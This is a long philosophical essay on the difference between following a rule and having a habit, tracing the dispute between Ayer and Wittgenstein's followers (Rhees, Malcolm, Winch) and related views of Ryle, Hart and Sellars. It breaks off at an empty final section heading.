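# Following a Rule and Having a Habit: The Dispute between Ayer and Wittgenstein's Followers

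## What is the difference between following a rule and having a habit supposed to be?

In the philosophy of language and mind, the central question about rule-following is what it takes for someone to do a thing correctly, as opposed to doing it regularly. For example, a teacher asks a pupil to count on in twos, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and carries on. A dog trainer blows a whistle and the dog sits. Both the pupil and the dog learned to do this through training, and anyone who had watched them for a week could predict what they would do. Most people would still say that the pupil is following a rule, but they would hesitate to say so of the dog, which seems only to have picked up a habit. The modern discussion starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and philosophers have disagreed for some seventy years about the basis for that hesitation.

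The pupil and the dog both show a *regularity*, which is a pattern in what someone or something does, described without calling any of it right or wrong. The tides show one too. A *habit* is an acquired tendency to do the same kind of thing in the same kind of circumstance. The dog has one, and so does a man who always puts his left shoe on first. A *disposition* is what a person or system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. The dog is disposed to sit at the whistle even when nobody is blowing it. A wine glass has no habits, but it is disposed to break if someone drops it.

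Nothing described so far leaves room for a mistake. If the man puts his right shoe on first one morning, he has only done something unusual. But when the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, the 11 is wrong, even if half the class writes it too. A *standard of correctness* is whatever makes an action right or wrong, as distinct from usual or unusual. A *practice* is an established way of acting that has such a standard, as counting and chess do. Philosophers disagree about whether a practice must be shared.

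The dog is a less clear-cut case than the shoes because its trainer has a rule that it must sit when the whistle blows. A dog that stays standing has failed by the trainer's standard. So the dog can *act in accord with a rule*, which means doing what the rule requires, whatever the cause. A pocket calculator can do this too. To *follow* a rule is to do what it requires because the rule requires it, with some grasp of what counts as right. Most of the argument is about what this grasp consists in, which the definition leaves open.

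The pupil's grasp of the rule need not be a conscious thought. Wittgenstein wrote that he follows a rule "blindly", and that a person who has to justify each step soon runs out of reasons and acts without them. He also asked whether calculating prodigies, who get the right result but cannot say how, should be said not to calculate. He left the question open, remarking only that there is a family of cases here. He therefore declined to make the ability to state a rule the test of following it.

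### Three questions about the difference

People who argue about the pupil and the dog tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether following a rule differs from having a habit at all. A sceptic could hold that the pupil merely has a very elaborate habit, and that we say "following a rule" to praise habits that suit us. The second is whether behaviour *constitutes* the difference, so that if two beings behaved exactly alike, either both would be following the rule or neither would. The third is whether watching someone behave is a good way to find out if they are following a rule.

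The evidence for a difference may not be what the difference consists in. A perfect forgery of a banknote matches a genuine note in every fibre, but only the genuine note was issued by a central bank. Paper and ink do not constitute the difference, yet they are good evidence of it because perfect forgeries are rare. A bridge's strength, by contrast, does consist in how it would behave under load, but watching pedestrians cross it for a year reveals very little about whether it would hold a train.

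The same combinations are open to a philosopher of rules. She may grant that a sensible test separates rule-followers from creatures of habit nearly every time, and still deny that rule-following is a matter of behaviour. Or she may hold that rule-following is only behaviour, but that the behaviour we observe is a poor sample. Someone might argue that a trainer could in principle get a dog to tap out every number the pupil writes. This is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't show that the dog and the pupil are alike unless we add the premise that only the tapping and the writing could make them differ.

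### What "behaviour alone" may include

The phrase "behaviour alone" does a lot of work in this debate, and people use it for very different amounts of material.

In the narrowest sense, a habit is a finite record of outputs, such as the numbers on the page or the sittings on the lawn. Wittgenstein used a famous example to argue against relying on such a record. A pupil has learned to write out series on orders such as "+ 2", and his teachers have tested him on numbers up to 1000. When they ask him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. They protest, but he points to the series and replies that he did go on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". His record below 1000 was flawless, and it fitted his way of going on as well as ours. Saul Kripke built a sceptical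 paradox out of such cases in 1982.

A broader use of "habit" covers all of someone's dispositions, including what the pupil *would* have written after 1000 on the day he had only reached 40. This helps because the odd pupil and the ordinary one have different dispositions long before they write different numbers. Wittgenstein saw the appeal of this use. Someone who has given the order "+ 2" may insist that he already knew then that 1002 should come after 1000. On Wittgenstein's account, this amounts to saying that he would have answered "1002" if asked. Wittgenstein did not doubt that he would have, and compared the claim to saying that one would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water.

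However, dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. A tired pupil is disposed to write 11 after 8. Wittgenstein's remarks about machines help here, though he aimed them at a slightly different confusion. We often treat a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol of a way of moving, as if its parts could move in no other way, and forget that real parts bend, break off and melt. A complete list of the real machine's dispositions would include the ways it can jam or break. It is not obvious how to work out from that list which movements the drawing represents, and anyone who wants to derive the rule from the pupil's dispositions faces the same problem.

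One may then add reactions to error. The pupil who has written 11 may stop, look back along the row, cross it out and write 10. This seems much closer to what people mean when they say he has grasped a rule, and it does not seem quite the same as a dog sitting more promptly after a scolding. But "he corrected his mistake" already includes a standard of correctness. In a report confined to regularities, one could say only "he crossed out one numeral and wrote another", which is equally true of a pupil who replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Anyone who claims that behaviour settles the matter should say which of the two descriptions counts as a description of behaviour.

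The widest addition is other people's reactions. When Wittgenstein described teaching someone to continue a pattern, he included what the teacher does. The teacher demonstrates, the learner does it after him, and the teacher influences him by agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. Elsewhere he asked whether someone could teach a dog to simulate pain. Perhaps one could get it to howl on particular occasions as though it hurt, he wrote, but the right surroundings for this to be real simulation would be missing. The howl itself might be indistinguishable from a howl of pain, so the reason it isn't a pretence lies in the surroundings.

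So "alone" is ambiguous. It can exclude inner states, such as thoughts and mechanisms in the head, or it can exclude other people. A philosopher may hold that behaviour is enough to make the pupil a rule-follower, but only if it includes the behaviour of his teachers and classmates as well as his own.

### The *Investigations* on rules and on private language

Wittgenstein was born in Vienna in 1889, taught at Cambridge and died in 1951. According to McGinn's *Wittgenstein and the Philosophical Investigations* (1997), he worked on the *Investigations* from about 1937 to 1945, and it appeared only after his death. It consists of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an unnamed objector. This makes it hard to extract doctrines from the book, and some commentators deny that it contains any.

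Wittgenstein's remarks on rules run from section 185, where a pupil following the order "+ 2" goes wrong at 1000, to section 242. McGinn starts her chapter on rules earlier, at section 138, with the discussion of understanding that leads up to the pupil. The remarks criticise a tempting picture of how such an order governs what comes after it, in which meaning the order has somehow taken all the steps already and the learner travels along rails that run invisibly to infinity. Wittgenstein thought this picture explained nothing. He also thought it didn't help to say that the learner has an intuition at each step, since an intuition can guide him wrongly as well as rightly. Adding an interpretation of the order fails too, because the interpretation is another expression that someone has to apply.

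Wittgenstein's own answer begins with something close to a habit. He asks what a signpost has to do with his actions, and replies that he has been trained to react to it in a particular way and now does so. The objector complains that this gives only a causal connection, because it explains how people came to go by the signpost but not what going by it consists in. Wittgenstein answers that he has also indicated that a person can go by a signpost only if there is a settled custom of using signposts.

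The exchange involves two senses of "determine". The first distinguishes kinds of formula, since y = 2x determines a value of y for each value of x and y > 2x does not. The second is causal, as when training determines that normal people write down the same value when given the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, confusing these senses produces the illusion that the formula's meaning itself shapes the course of events. The whistle and the dog plainly have the causal connection, but they might lack anything that corresponds to the custom.

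Wittgenstein's remarks imply that a rule-follower has to behave regularly, and that whatever separates him from the dog is additional to this regularity. Wittgenstein imagined a people whose speech has no regular connection with what they do, although their actions fall into confusion if someone gags them. He judged that their speech had too little regularity to count as language. He also imagined a man who guides one point of a pair of compasses along a line that serves as his "rule" and draws a line with the other, opening and closing the compasses with apparent precision. Onlookers can find no regularity in this and cannot learn his way from him, and they might well say that the original line is not a rule.

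Wittgenstein's sections on rules end by discussing agreement. Mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, and Wittgenstein counted this among the conditions under which language works. An objector asks whether human agreement then decides what is true. Wittgenstein replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is an agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. Readers disagree about how far rule-following depends on this agreement. On the *community view*, there can be rule-following only where a community agrees in its actions, while on the *individual view*, one person's regular, self-correcting conduct can be enough.

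From section 243, Wittgenstein applied the same reasoning to a new subject, the *private language*, whose words refer to what only its speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. A diary in cipher doesn't count, since someone might crack the cipher. Nor does the speech of people who talk only to themselves, since Wittgenstein allowed that such people could exist and that an explorer might manage to translate them. His test case is a person who writes "S" in a calendar whenever a certain sensation recurs, and who has fixed the meaning of "S" only by attending to the sensation. Wittgenstein argued that this diarist has no criterion for whether "S" is the right thing to write on a later day. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so talk of "right" has no place here. Wittgenstein had made the same point about rules in section 202, where he said that thinking one is following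 a rule is not following it, and so nobody can follow a rule "privately".

The difficulty begins with the word "privately", which could describe a speaker whom nobody could understand (a *private* speaker) or one who merely has nobody around (a *solitary* speaker). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one function of the private language argument is to show that language depends on the *possibility* of agreement in human behaviour. A solitary speaker whose words a visitor could learn seems to meet that condition. Other readers have taken the argument to require an actual society. The natural test case for these two readings is a *lifelong Crusoe*, an imagined person who has lived alone since before learning to speak.

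### The dispute and its dates

A. J. Ayer (1910–1989) made his name in 1936 with *Language, Truth, and Logic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* places him in the empiricist line of Locke, Hume and Russell. He had admired Wittgenstein's early work since he was a student at Oxford and had wanted to study with him, but his tutor Gilbert Ryle sent him to Vienna instead. By 1954 he was a professor in London. Rush Rhees, who was closer to Wittgenstein, took notes at his lectures in the 1930s, translated an early draft of the *Investigations*, and edited the published book with Elizabeth Anscombe.

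Ayer (1954) and Rhees (1954) each contributed a paper titled *Can there be a private language?* to a symposium published by the Aristotelian Society. Ayer discussed how Wittgenstein and the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap had treated the subject, and Rhees replied. The symposium was about private language, not the difference between a rule and a habit. Ayer brought rule-following into the exchange with his example of a Crusoe who invents signs and uses them correctly with no one to check him.

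Two influential reviews of the *Investigations* came out in the same year, one by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson and the other by Norman Malcolm, an American who had attended Wittgenstein's lectures from 1939. Many readers took Malcolm's review as a faithful statement of Wittgenstein's thought, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it became the target of many supposed refutations. The entry calls it a striking example of how commentators build a set of views from isolated remarks, with only a tenuous link to the original. A refutation of Wittgenstein from those years may therefore apply to Malcolm's reading rather than to Wittgenstein's own views.

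Four years later, Peter Winch set out the contrast between rule and habit in full in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). McGinn names Winch among the philosophers who developed their own thought along distinctly Wittgensteinian lines. Winch compared a trained dog with a human learner, but he was arguing against the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott rather than Ayer. Oakeshott had given habit a large place in moral conduct. Ayer returned to Wittgenstein in a 1985 book, *Wittgenstein*. By then, Kripke's book had shifted much of the debate from private language to whether any words, public or private, mean anything.

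Ayer and Winch were thus answering different questions, but both questions involve the standard of correctness. Winch needed this standard to distinguish the pupil, who follows a rule, from the dog, which only has a habit. Ayer thought that a man with no teacher or companions could have such a standard. If Ayer was right, the difference between the pupil and the dog must lie in something the pupil could have had without a teacher or classmates.

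## Could a person alone since infancy follow a rule?

Ayer opened his 1954 paper by granting that private languages exist in an ordinary sense, such as thieves' slang, family jargon and the words a secretive diarist makes up. These, like the diary in cipher, pose no problem for Wittgenstein. As Otálora explains in *Wittgenstein vs. Ayer acerca del lenguaje privado*, Ayer thought that Wittgenstein's argument rested on two false assumptions. The first is that nobody can understand a sign unless they can observe what it stands for, or at least something that naturally goes with it, as crying goes with pain. The second is that a person can give a sign a meaning only if somebody else could understand it. Ayer rejected the first partly because people understand statements about the past, which nobody can observe. To refute the second, he used his example of a Crusoe who has been alone since infancy.

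A visitor could learn the word Ayer's Crusoe uses for gulls, so his language is not private. His case is consistent with the claim that somebody else must be *capable* of understanding a language. It is a counterexample to a stronger claim, which the encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* lists as a separate thesis, that a man who has always lived in isolation cannot possess a language even if another person could understand his sounds. As Asaro (1994) reconstructs the argument in *A Case for Private Language*, Ayer first argues that a solitary speaker could have a language, then extends the result to words for private sensations. Even if Ayer is right about the solitary speaker, he could be wrong about the sensations.

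### The islander and his birds

In Ayer's story, an animal rears the abandoned baby, as the wolf reared Romulus and Remus, until he can look after himself. The grown man recognises many things on the island, in the sense that he adapts his behaviour to them, for example by eating one sort of berry and leaving another. A fox could do this too. Ayer then asks whether it is inconceivable that the man should also *name* these things. He admits that there may be psychological reasons to doubt that such a person ever would, and claims only that there is no contradiction in supposing it.

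Ayer then described how the man could make a mistake. The islander sees a bird fly past and takes it for the same kind as one he has already named, but it is different enough that he would have given it another name if he had looked more closely. Ayer insisted that this is a mistake even if it makes no practical difference to the islander.

This example connects naming with rules. If the man can *misname* a bird, and not merely make an unusual noise at one, then his use of names has a standard of correctness that no teacher or neighbour gave him.

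Ayer then moved from birds to sensations. The islander may think an ache is of the same kind as an earlier one when it isn't. Ayer conceded that the same bird may come back and give the man another chance to notice his error, whereas the old ache cannot. He thought this a small advantage, because the man still has to rely on his memory to tell that it is the same bird. Ayer argued that if the man can rely on memory to identify birds, he should be able to rely on it to identify aches.

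He also asked what would change when Man Friday landed. It would be hard to argue that the islander could keep a diary only from then on. According to Otálora's account of the paper, the islander could teach Friday the names of plants and birds by pointing at them. He couldn't point to a sensation, so Friday would not learn his words for sensations, but Ayer saw no reason why the islander would have to stop using them.

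This argument is less decisive than it looks, because some things do gain their status only when other people arrive. Suppose the islander had collected polished shells, and a trader landed who would accept them in exchange for fish. The shells would then become money, though the shells themselves had not changed. But if he had scratched a map of the reefs on bark, he could have used it to find his way home for years before anyone else saw it. Ayer thought words could be like the map, while his opponents thought they were more like the shells. Friday's arrival is compatible with either view.

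### Marks that go with things

According to Cockburn's *Rush Rhees*, Rhees's reply to Ayer is among the best-known writings he published in his lifetime. Rhees did not dispute that a solitary man might make marks in a regular way. The man might make the same mark whenever he saw a certain bird, and an onlooker might learn to predict when he would make it. But Rhees denied that this would amount to a language. To call a mark a *name* is to give it a place among other things people say, such as asking which bird it was or denying that it was that one.

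A person who already speaks can invent new words, or even a whole new language, because he knows what it is to ask, describe and name. Ayer's islander would have to invent speaking itself. Rhees thought nobody could do that, because language goes with a way of living, and a language invented by someone who had never spoken would be no more than a wallpaper pattern. On his view, the islander might act just as if he meant something by his marks and still mean nothing.

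Wittgenstein made a similar comparison in his lectures of 1946–47. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, quotes it from the recollections of Peter Geach, a philosopher who attended them. Someone may work out a chess move on a few squares sketched on a scrap of paper, but the sketch has significance only through its connection with the whole practice of playing chess.

Rhees's objection is a good one against an islander who utters a sound at a bird and does nothing else with it, since he has not named the bird. But Ayer could describe an islander who does more with his sign. He might scratch it next to his sign for a cove, and go to that cove the next morning to hunt. He might cross it out when the birds have left, or use it to keep a tally of eggs. His marks would then be connected with one another and with the way he lives. Rhees would have to say that this is still not enough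 because a way of living has to be shared, but the comparison with wallpaper supports only the demand for connections.

Rhees also applied his demand to people who are not alone. Wittgenstein imagined two builders whose entire language is four words, which one of them uses to call for different kinds of building stone. In "Wittgenstein's Builders", the other early paper that Cockburn singles out, Rhees doubted that this could be anyone's entire language. If he was right, the builders lack a language for some reason other than solitude, and the islander may too.

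### The observer and the parrot

In his review of the *Investigations*, Strawson considered the islander from an observer's point of view. He imagined a man who has never belonged to a human society and who devises a language for his own use. An observer studying him notices that his words and sentences correlate with his actions and surroundings, and forms hypotheses about what the words mean. In time the observer may learn to speak the language, and then each man's practice serves as a check on the other's. Strawson thought it would be absurd to say that the words had no meaning until then.

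Malcolm replied in his own review by supposing that the islander utters a certain sound whenever a cow is present and never otherwise. He asked what makes the sound a word, and what makes it the word for a cow. A parrot might do the same, and Malcolm doubted that Strawson would count the parrot's sound as a word. He complained that Strawson wrote as if there were no difficulty, as if the man simply *made* his sound refer to something.

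Malcolm asks what the islander had before the observer arrived. The observer's success doesn't settle this, however good it is as evidence. A perfect correlation with cows isn't the answer either, since an alarm on a cattle gate could have the same correlation.

Still, Strawson's observer has more evidence than a correlation between sounds and cows, because he also watches what the man does. The islander might use the sound while looking for a stray cow, or take it back when the animal he was referring to turns out to be a deer. Malcolm's parrot does neither, so it is no counterexample to the claim that a richer pattern of use would be enough for following a rule. The parrot is also weak support for the view that a society is needed, since we would be no readier to say that fifty parrots had a word for cows if they all made the same sound at them.

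### When is a bird different enough?

In 1958 Winch applied Malcolm's question to the words Strawson and Ayer used to describe their islanders. He said Strawson had used "language", "words" and "meaning" without quotation marks, although the dispute was about whether those terms apply. If a member of a society made the same sounds and movements as an islander, we could properly say that he was speaking, but it doesn't follow that we can say so of a man who has never had a society.

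Winch had the same complaint about two expressions in Ayer's story of the misnamed bird, "naming" and "sufficiently different". On Ayer's account, the islander has made a mistake because the new bird is sufficiently different from the old one to deserve another name. But any two birds differ in something, such as a scar or a year in age, and whether a difference matters depends on which word the man is using. Words meaning "gull", "young gull" and "seabird" would divide the same flock in three ways, so no fact about the birds alone can show that he has gone wrong. Winch concluded that Ayer could not use a "sufficient" difference to explain how a lone man comes to have a rule, because "sufficient" gets its meaning from the rule.

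## What would a habit have to gain to become rule-following?

Winch's criticism of Ayer takes up only a few pages of *The Idea of a Social Science*. He wrote the book to show that understanding human conduct requires understanding the rules people act on, and in its second chapter he had to explain how acting on a rule differs from having a habit. There he criticised Oakeshott's defence of habitual conduct.

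### Oakeshott's habits and Winch's test

In his 1948 essay "The Tower of Babel", Oakeshott described two forms of moral life. In one, people apply rules they can state or pursue ideals they have thought about. In the other, they act from habit, without first considering a principle. Children acquire these habits much as they acquire their native language, by living with people who already behave that way. Oakeshott thought such an upbringing enables people to act well without hesitation, though it may leave them unable to explain their conduct in general terms.

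Winch agreed with Oakeshott that precepts get their sense from the activities in which people apply them, so nobody could learn how to behave by memorising precepts alone. But he took Oakeshott to mean that a person follows a rule only when he consciously applies it, and otherwise has a habit. On that view, a pupil who counts in twos without saying "add two" to himself has only a habit. Winch's own test was whether it makes sense to distinguish a right way from a wrong way of doing what the person does. The person need not be able to state the rule. By this test the pupil is following a rule, but the man who always puts on his left shoe first is not, however carefully he does it.

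Callahan argues in *Winch on Following a Rule* that Winch misread Oakeshott. Oakeshott was an idealist who held that all experience involves some thought, so he could not have meant that habitual conduct is free of reflection. If Callahan is right, Oakeshott and Winch disagreed mostly about the word "habit". But Winch would still need to say how a decent person's habits differ from habits that involve no understanding at all, such as those of the dog in his example.

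### The dog with the sugar

A man teaches his dog to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until he gives the word. One evening the dog eats the sugar too soon. It has failed by its trainer's standard, just like a dog that stays standing at the whistle. So there is a right and a wrong way of doing the trick, and the dog passes Winch's test.

Winch answered that we can say the dog has mastered a trick only because of its relation to human beings, and that no description of its behaviour in isolation, however detailed, would explain what we mean by this. Callahan calls this "sheer assertion", and it proves less than Winch needed, because the pupil also got his standard from somebody else. Winch therefore needed a further condition that the pupil meets and the dog does not.

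Winch concluded that, to follow a rule, a learner has to grasp what *counts* as doing the same as his teacher, and not merely do it. A child who watches someone write 1, 2, 3 and then writes 1, 2, 3 himself has copied the figures but has not continued the series. The dog does the same thing each evening, but its owner, not the dog, counts sugar on the nose in the kitchen and in the garden as the same trick.

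Winch then distinguished two senses of "because of". When asked to continue beyond 100, the pupil writes 101 because of his past training, and the dog keeps still because of its past training. Winch held that the dog's training is only a causal influence, whereas the pupil knows the right way to continue *on the basis of* what his teacher taught him. Winch could accept that training caused the pupil to write 101. He needed only to add that the training gives the pupil something to appeal to, for instance when he answers "that's how you showed me".

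Winch also turned one of Oakeshott's remarks against him. Oakeshott had said that moral life is conduct to which there is an alternative, and Winch asked what it takes to have one. An honest man who badly needs money may leave someone else's alone without ever thinking of taking it. He still has the alternative of stealing, because he understands what he is doing and therefore what it would be to act otherwise. Winch thought the dog has no alternative because it has no conception of what it is doing.

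Winch must mean that the dog could not understand eating the sugar early as an alternative to waiting, since it is able to eat it early and sometimes does. The honest man does understand stealing as an alternative, even while he acts purely from habit. So a habit can become rule-following and still be a habit, provided the person understands what he is doing.

### Would the understanding show?

Winch thought this understanding makes the pupil behave differently from the dog in ways a teacher can detect. The teacher judges the pupil by whether he can do things that he could not simply have copied, and Winch argued that only someone capable of reflection can adapt a rule to new circumstances. In *Rules and Social Behavior in Peter Winch*, Fairhurst (2019) illustrates this with two people who both write 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 when told to add one each time. When asked to start from 50, one of them adapts,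 while the other, who has only a blind habit, writes out the same series as before.

But adapting to new cases isn't enough, because dogs do it too. A dog that learned its trick with sugar may well do it with a biscuit, or at the command of the owner's daughter. Callahan also cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that Pavlov's dogs did not jump and snap at the bell as if it were food. They had learned to expect an event from a sign, which is more than a reflex. If the bell rings and no food comes, the dog's expectation is mistaken, but the dog has not done anything incorrectly.

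The difference shows more clearly in how the learner responds to correction. Suppose the owner scolds the dog by mistake after it has done the trick perfectly. The dog may cower, or do the trick differently next time. If a teacher crosses out the pupil's 10 after 8 by mistake, the pupil may object that it was right. He is then treating the teacher's reaction as something that can be wrong, so he is not merely adjusting to approval. An objection is not conclusive evidence, since a timid pupil might say nothing and a clever trainer might teach a dog to bark whenever someone scolds it unfairly. Still, we would expect an objection from a pupil who understands the rule, but not from one who only has a habit of pleasing the teacher.

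### Ryle on drill and training

Ryle (1949), Ayer's former tutor, drew a similar distinction in *The Concept of Mind*, nine years before Winch. He wanted to explain intelligent action without supposing that a hidden act of thinking comes before each visible act. He conceded that we may not be able to tell from a single performance whether it was intelligent. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises that entail it. One boy may give by rote the same answer that another boy has worked out.

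Ryle's remedy was to look at more performances. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, onlookers can tell whether it was luck by watching what happens when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and by listening to the advice he gives his neighbour. Ryle thought a modest number of such performances was generally enough to establish beyond reasonable doubt whether the man could shoot. The onlookers are asking about his dispositions, which are more complex than a smoker's disposition to light his pipe because a skill, like the pride of Jane Austen's heroine, can show itself in indefinitely many ways.

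According to Ryle, each performance of a mere habit is "a replica of its predecessors". In intelligent practice, people modify what they do based on what they did before. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark experiments, avoids repeating his mistakes and keeps any new trick that works, so he is teaching himself to walk in those conditions while he walks. Drill produces habits by imposing repetition. Training includes plenty of drill, but the trainer also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment.

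Ryle separated skills from routines, whereas Winch separated conduct that the agent understands as right or wrong from conduct that he doesn't, so they classify some cases differently. A recruit drilled until he can slope arms in his sleep has a habit on Ryle's account. On Winch's account he is following a rule, because he knows the right way to slope arms. A cat that gets quicker at opening a gate meets Ryle's test for a skill, since it modifies its performance in the light of earlier ones. It isn't following a rule in Winch's sense, because there is no rule for opening gates that it could have grasped.

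The case of the recruit supports Brett's argument in *Human Habits* (1981) that the same behaviour can be both habitual and rule-governed, which he thought Winch and Oakeshott had both missed. In a note, Brett recalls a night watchman who used to look into Brett's office, say hello and switch off the light from force of habit, leaving Brett in the dark. The watchman would have thought this silly if he had realised what he was doing. He acted without paying attention but could still have judged what he did, and the same is true of Winch's honest man.

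Ryle also helps with Fairhurst's worry about Winch, that it is hard to see how a person could reflect on a rule he cannot state. Ryle described a boy who learns chess without hearing the rules, by watching games and noticing which of his own moves the other players allow. He makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. He could teach a beginner by cancelling the beginner's false moves. He can apply the rules to a doubtful case without a formula to consult, because he can tell a legal move from an illegal one.

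### Hart on criticism

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, used the distinction between habits and rules for a different purpose, to criticize the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's theory of law. Austin had explained law as the commands of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who threatens those who don't. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", Hart argued that this could not explain a legal system, because ideas such as habit, obedience and threat do not yield the idea of a rule, even in combination.

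Hart compared a group's habits with its rules. Most people in a town may go to the cinema on Saturday nights, and most men may take off their hats in church. Neighbours need not object if someone stays at home on Saturday, but if a man keeps his hat on in church, others regard this as a fault and press him to conform. Most of them also think that his departure from the usual behaviour is a good reason to criticise him. For the group to have a rule, at least some members must also regard the behaviour as a standard for everyone, which they express with words like "ought" and "wrong". Hart called this the internal aspect of rules. He denied that it was a matter of feelings, since a person may accept a rule without feeling any compulsion to obey it.

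An observer who stays outside this point of view can watch a junction for a few weeks and then predict that drivers will stop when the light turns red, and that a driver who doesn't will probably meet with hostility. Hart wrote that for this observer the red light is a sign that people will stop, as clouds are a sign that it will rain. The drivers treat it as a signal *to* stop, and so as a reason for stopping. Even if all the observer's predictions are correct, his description leaves out how the drivers treat the light.

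Hart's account gives behaviour a larger role than Winch's, because criticism is something that people do. But hostility towards the deviant is not enough for a rule. Hens may peck at a hen that looks odd without having a rule about plumage. Hostility becomes criticism when the critics take the deviation to justify it, which is a judgment about right and wrong and not just another reaction. Even criticism that people think justified may not be enough for a rule. Pedestrians stand back from the kerb when they wait to cross a busy road, call people careless who don't, and think this criticism justified. They have excellent reasons for standing back, yet there seems to be no *rule* about it. Hart was also describing the social rules of a group, so his account leaves open whether one person could have a rule of his own.

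### Sellars on the bee

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that an infinite regress follows if learning a language is learning to obey its rules. A person can obey a rule only if he understands it, and to understand a rule in words he must already know a language. He would then have had to learn the rules of *that* language first, and so on. It doesn't help to say that speakers merely happen to conform to the rules, because then it would be a coincidence that what they say fits together as a language.

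Sellars looked for something between mere habit and rule-following, and his example was the dance of a honeybee returning from a field of clover. The bee's turns and wiggles tell the other bees where the clover is. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind, but each wiggle still occurs *because of* the pattern, since bees whose nervous systems produced such dances survived better and passed those nervous systems on. Sellars later called such behaviour "pattern-governed", and allowed that a trainer's reinforcement could produce it, as natural selection does in bees.

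Winch's dog fits this description well. Its owner had a trick in mind, so he rewarded the dog when it kept still and scolded it when it didn't. The dog therefore keeps still because the trick requires it. This is a third sense of "because of", in addition to the two Winch distinguished. It involves more than the causal influence of past events but less than the pupil's knowledge of what is right. The dog comes close to following a rule but still lacks a grasp of what counts as right.

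Sellars's category of pattern-governed behaviour also makes the contrast between conditioned animals and understanding humans seem less sharp, since a small child's first words may be pattern-governed too. But while the category explains why behaviour fits a pattern, it doesn't explain how anyone comes to treat the pattern as correct. Gauker (2025) makes a related complaint about Sellars's later account of meaning, which explains an expression's meaning by the rule-governed moves in which speakers use it. In Gauker's view, Sellars did not clearly explain what these moves are.

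### Mistakes that break no rule

Winch wrote that the idea of following a rule is "logically inseparable" from the idea of making a mistake. Roth (2003), in *Mistakes*, agrees that anyone following a rule can make a mistake, since a rule has to exclude something, but he denies that a person must be following a rule to make one. After his small daughter Emma had correctly counted the objects in front of her, she went on counting, pointing again and again at the same ones. Her mistake showed that she lacked a rule. When a man on a television dating show tried and failed to impress his companion, Roth could find no rule that he had broken. No one has a theory of which actions impress people, so saying that the man broke a hidden rule would explain nothing.

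Roth also uses a story by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in which a man shoots a donkey that he believes is his own, then finds that it was his neighbour's. The man was mistaken about which donkey it was, but he needs to revise nothing else in his view of the world. Ayer's islander, who takes a passing bird for a gull, may be making only the same kind of mistake. A cat can make such a mistake too, when it pounces on a leaf that it takes for a mouse. Ayer needed the islander to have used a *name* incorrectly, and a false belief about a bird does not establish that by itself.

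Colwyn Williamson had earlier accused Winch of flawed reasoning in *Following a Rule* (1989). According to Fairhurst, one of Williamson's charges is that Winch affirmed the consequent. The claim "where there are rules, there are right and wrong ways" doesn't imply that where there are right and wrong ways, there are rules. Brett gives everyday examples, such as holding a guitar or turning on a tape recorder, which one can do wrongly though no rule governs them.

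Winch's natural defence is to distinguish kinds of wrongness. The man on the date failed to get what he wanted, and a beginner's way of holding the guitar is wrong because it makes playing harder. The pupil's 11 is wrong even if he wanted to write 11 and it does him no harm. This is a real difference, but if Winch's test covers right and wrong ways of any kind, holding a guitar passes it. If it covers only ways that are right or wrong according to a rule, we must know whether there is a rule before we can apply the test.

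The condition about understanding doesn't exclude guitar playing either, because a guitar teacher understands what counts as a bad grip. Winch's two conditions apply to anyone who acts under a standard of correctness that they grasp, and only some of these people are following rules. He can still distinguish the pupil from the dog, but he cannot conclude that a rule is involved every time someone distinguishes right from wrong.

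### Rules that the agent never followed

Williamson found another fault in the wording of the test. Winch wanted to know whether a man's actions *are* the application of a rule, but he tested this by asking whether it *makes sense* to speak of a right and a wrong way to act. As Fairhurst reports the argument, this replaces a question about the man with one about what an observer could intelligibly suppose. A scholar could work out rules from Dostoyevsky's novels and use them to write in his manner, but it doesn't follow that Dostoyevsky used those rules. They might not have existed in any form until the scholar wrote them down.

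Williamson mentions a real case in a footnote. The jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins read a critic's account of his style and tried to play as it described, but this only confused him and he eventually gave up. Even if the account was accurate, Rollins had not been using it to play before he read it. Callahan makes the same point about birds. An observer can summarise how a flock moves with a few simple rules, such as keeping a constant distance from one's neighbour, but he has abstracted these rules from the birds' behaviour and has not found that they guide it.

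One of Winch's own examples shows that he needed more than his test. A man may go into a polling station, mark a paper and put it in the box with no idea what this means. Winch denied that such a man is voting, even if the officials count his paper and it helps to bring in a government. But there is a right and a wrong way to mark a ballot, so the test would count him as following the voting rules, as Fairhurst observes. To exclude him, Winch has to require, as he did with the dog, that the agent understand what he is doing.

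Fairhurst revises Winch's test so that an agent follows a rule only if he acknowledges what the rule commits him to and entitles him to do, and an observer could attribute the same commitments and entitlements to him. The man at the polling station acknowledges no such commitments or entitlements, so he is not following a rule on this test. The revision also fixes a problem with Winch's original test, which allowed two observers to attribute incompatible rules to the same action. Fairhurst has observers check their attributions against what the agent himself acknowledges.

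The repair has a drawback, because Fairhurst defines a rule as something that arises from a joint commitment among several agents. A lifelong Crusoe has nobody to make such a commitment with, so the definition excludes him whatever he does. Fairhurst was revising Winch and had no need to argue with Ayer. But anyone who wants to use his test against Ayer would have to justify the joint-commitment requirement separately, since a solitary man might acknowledge a standard without such a commitment.

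### Acts with no wrong way

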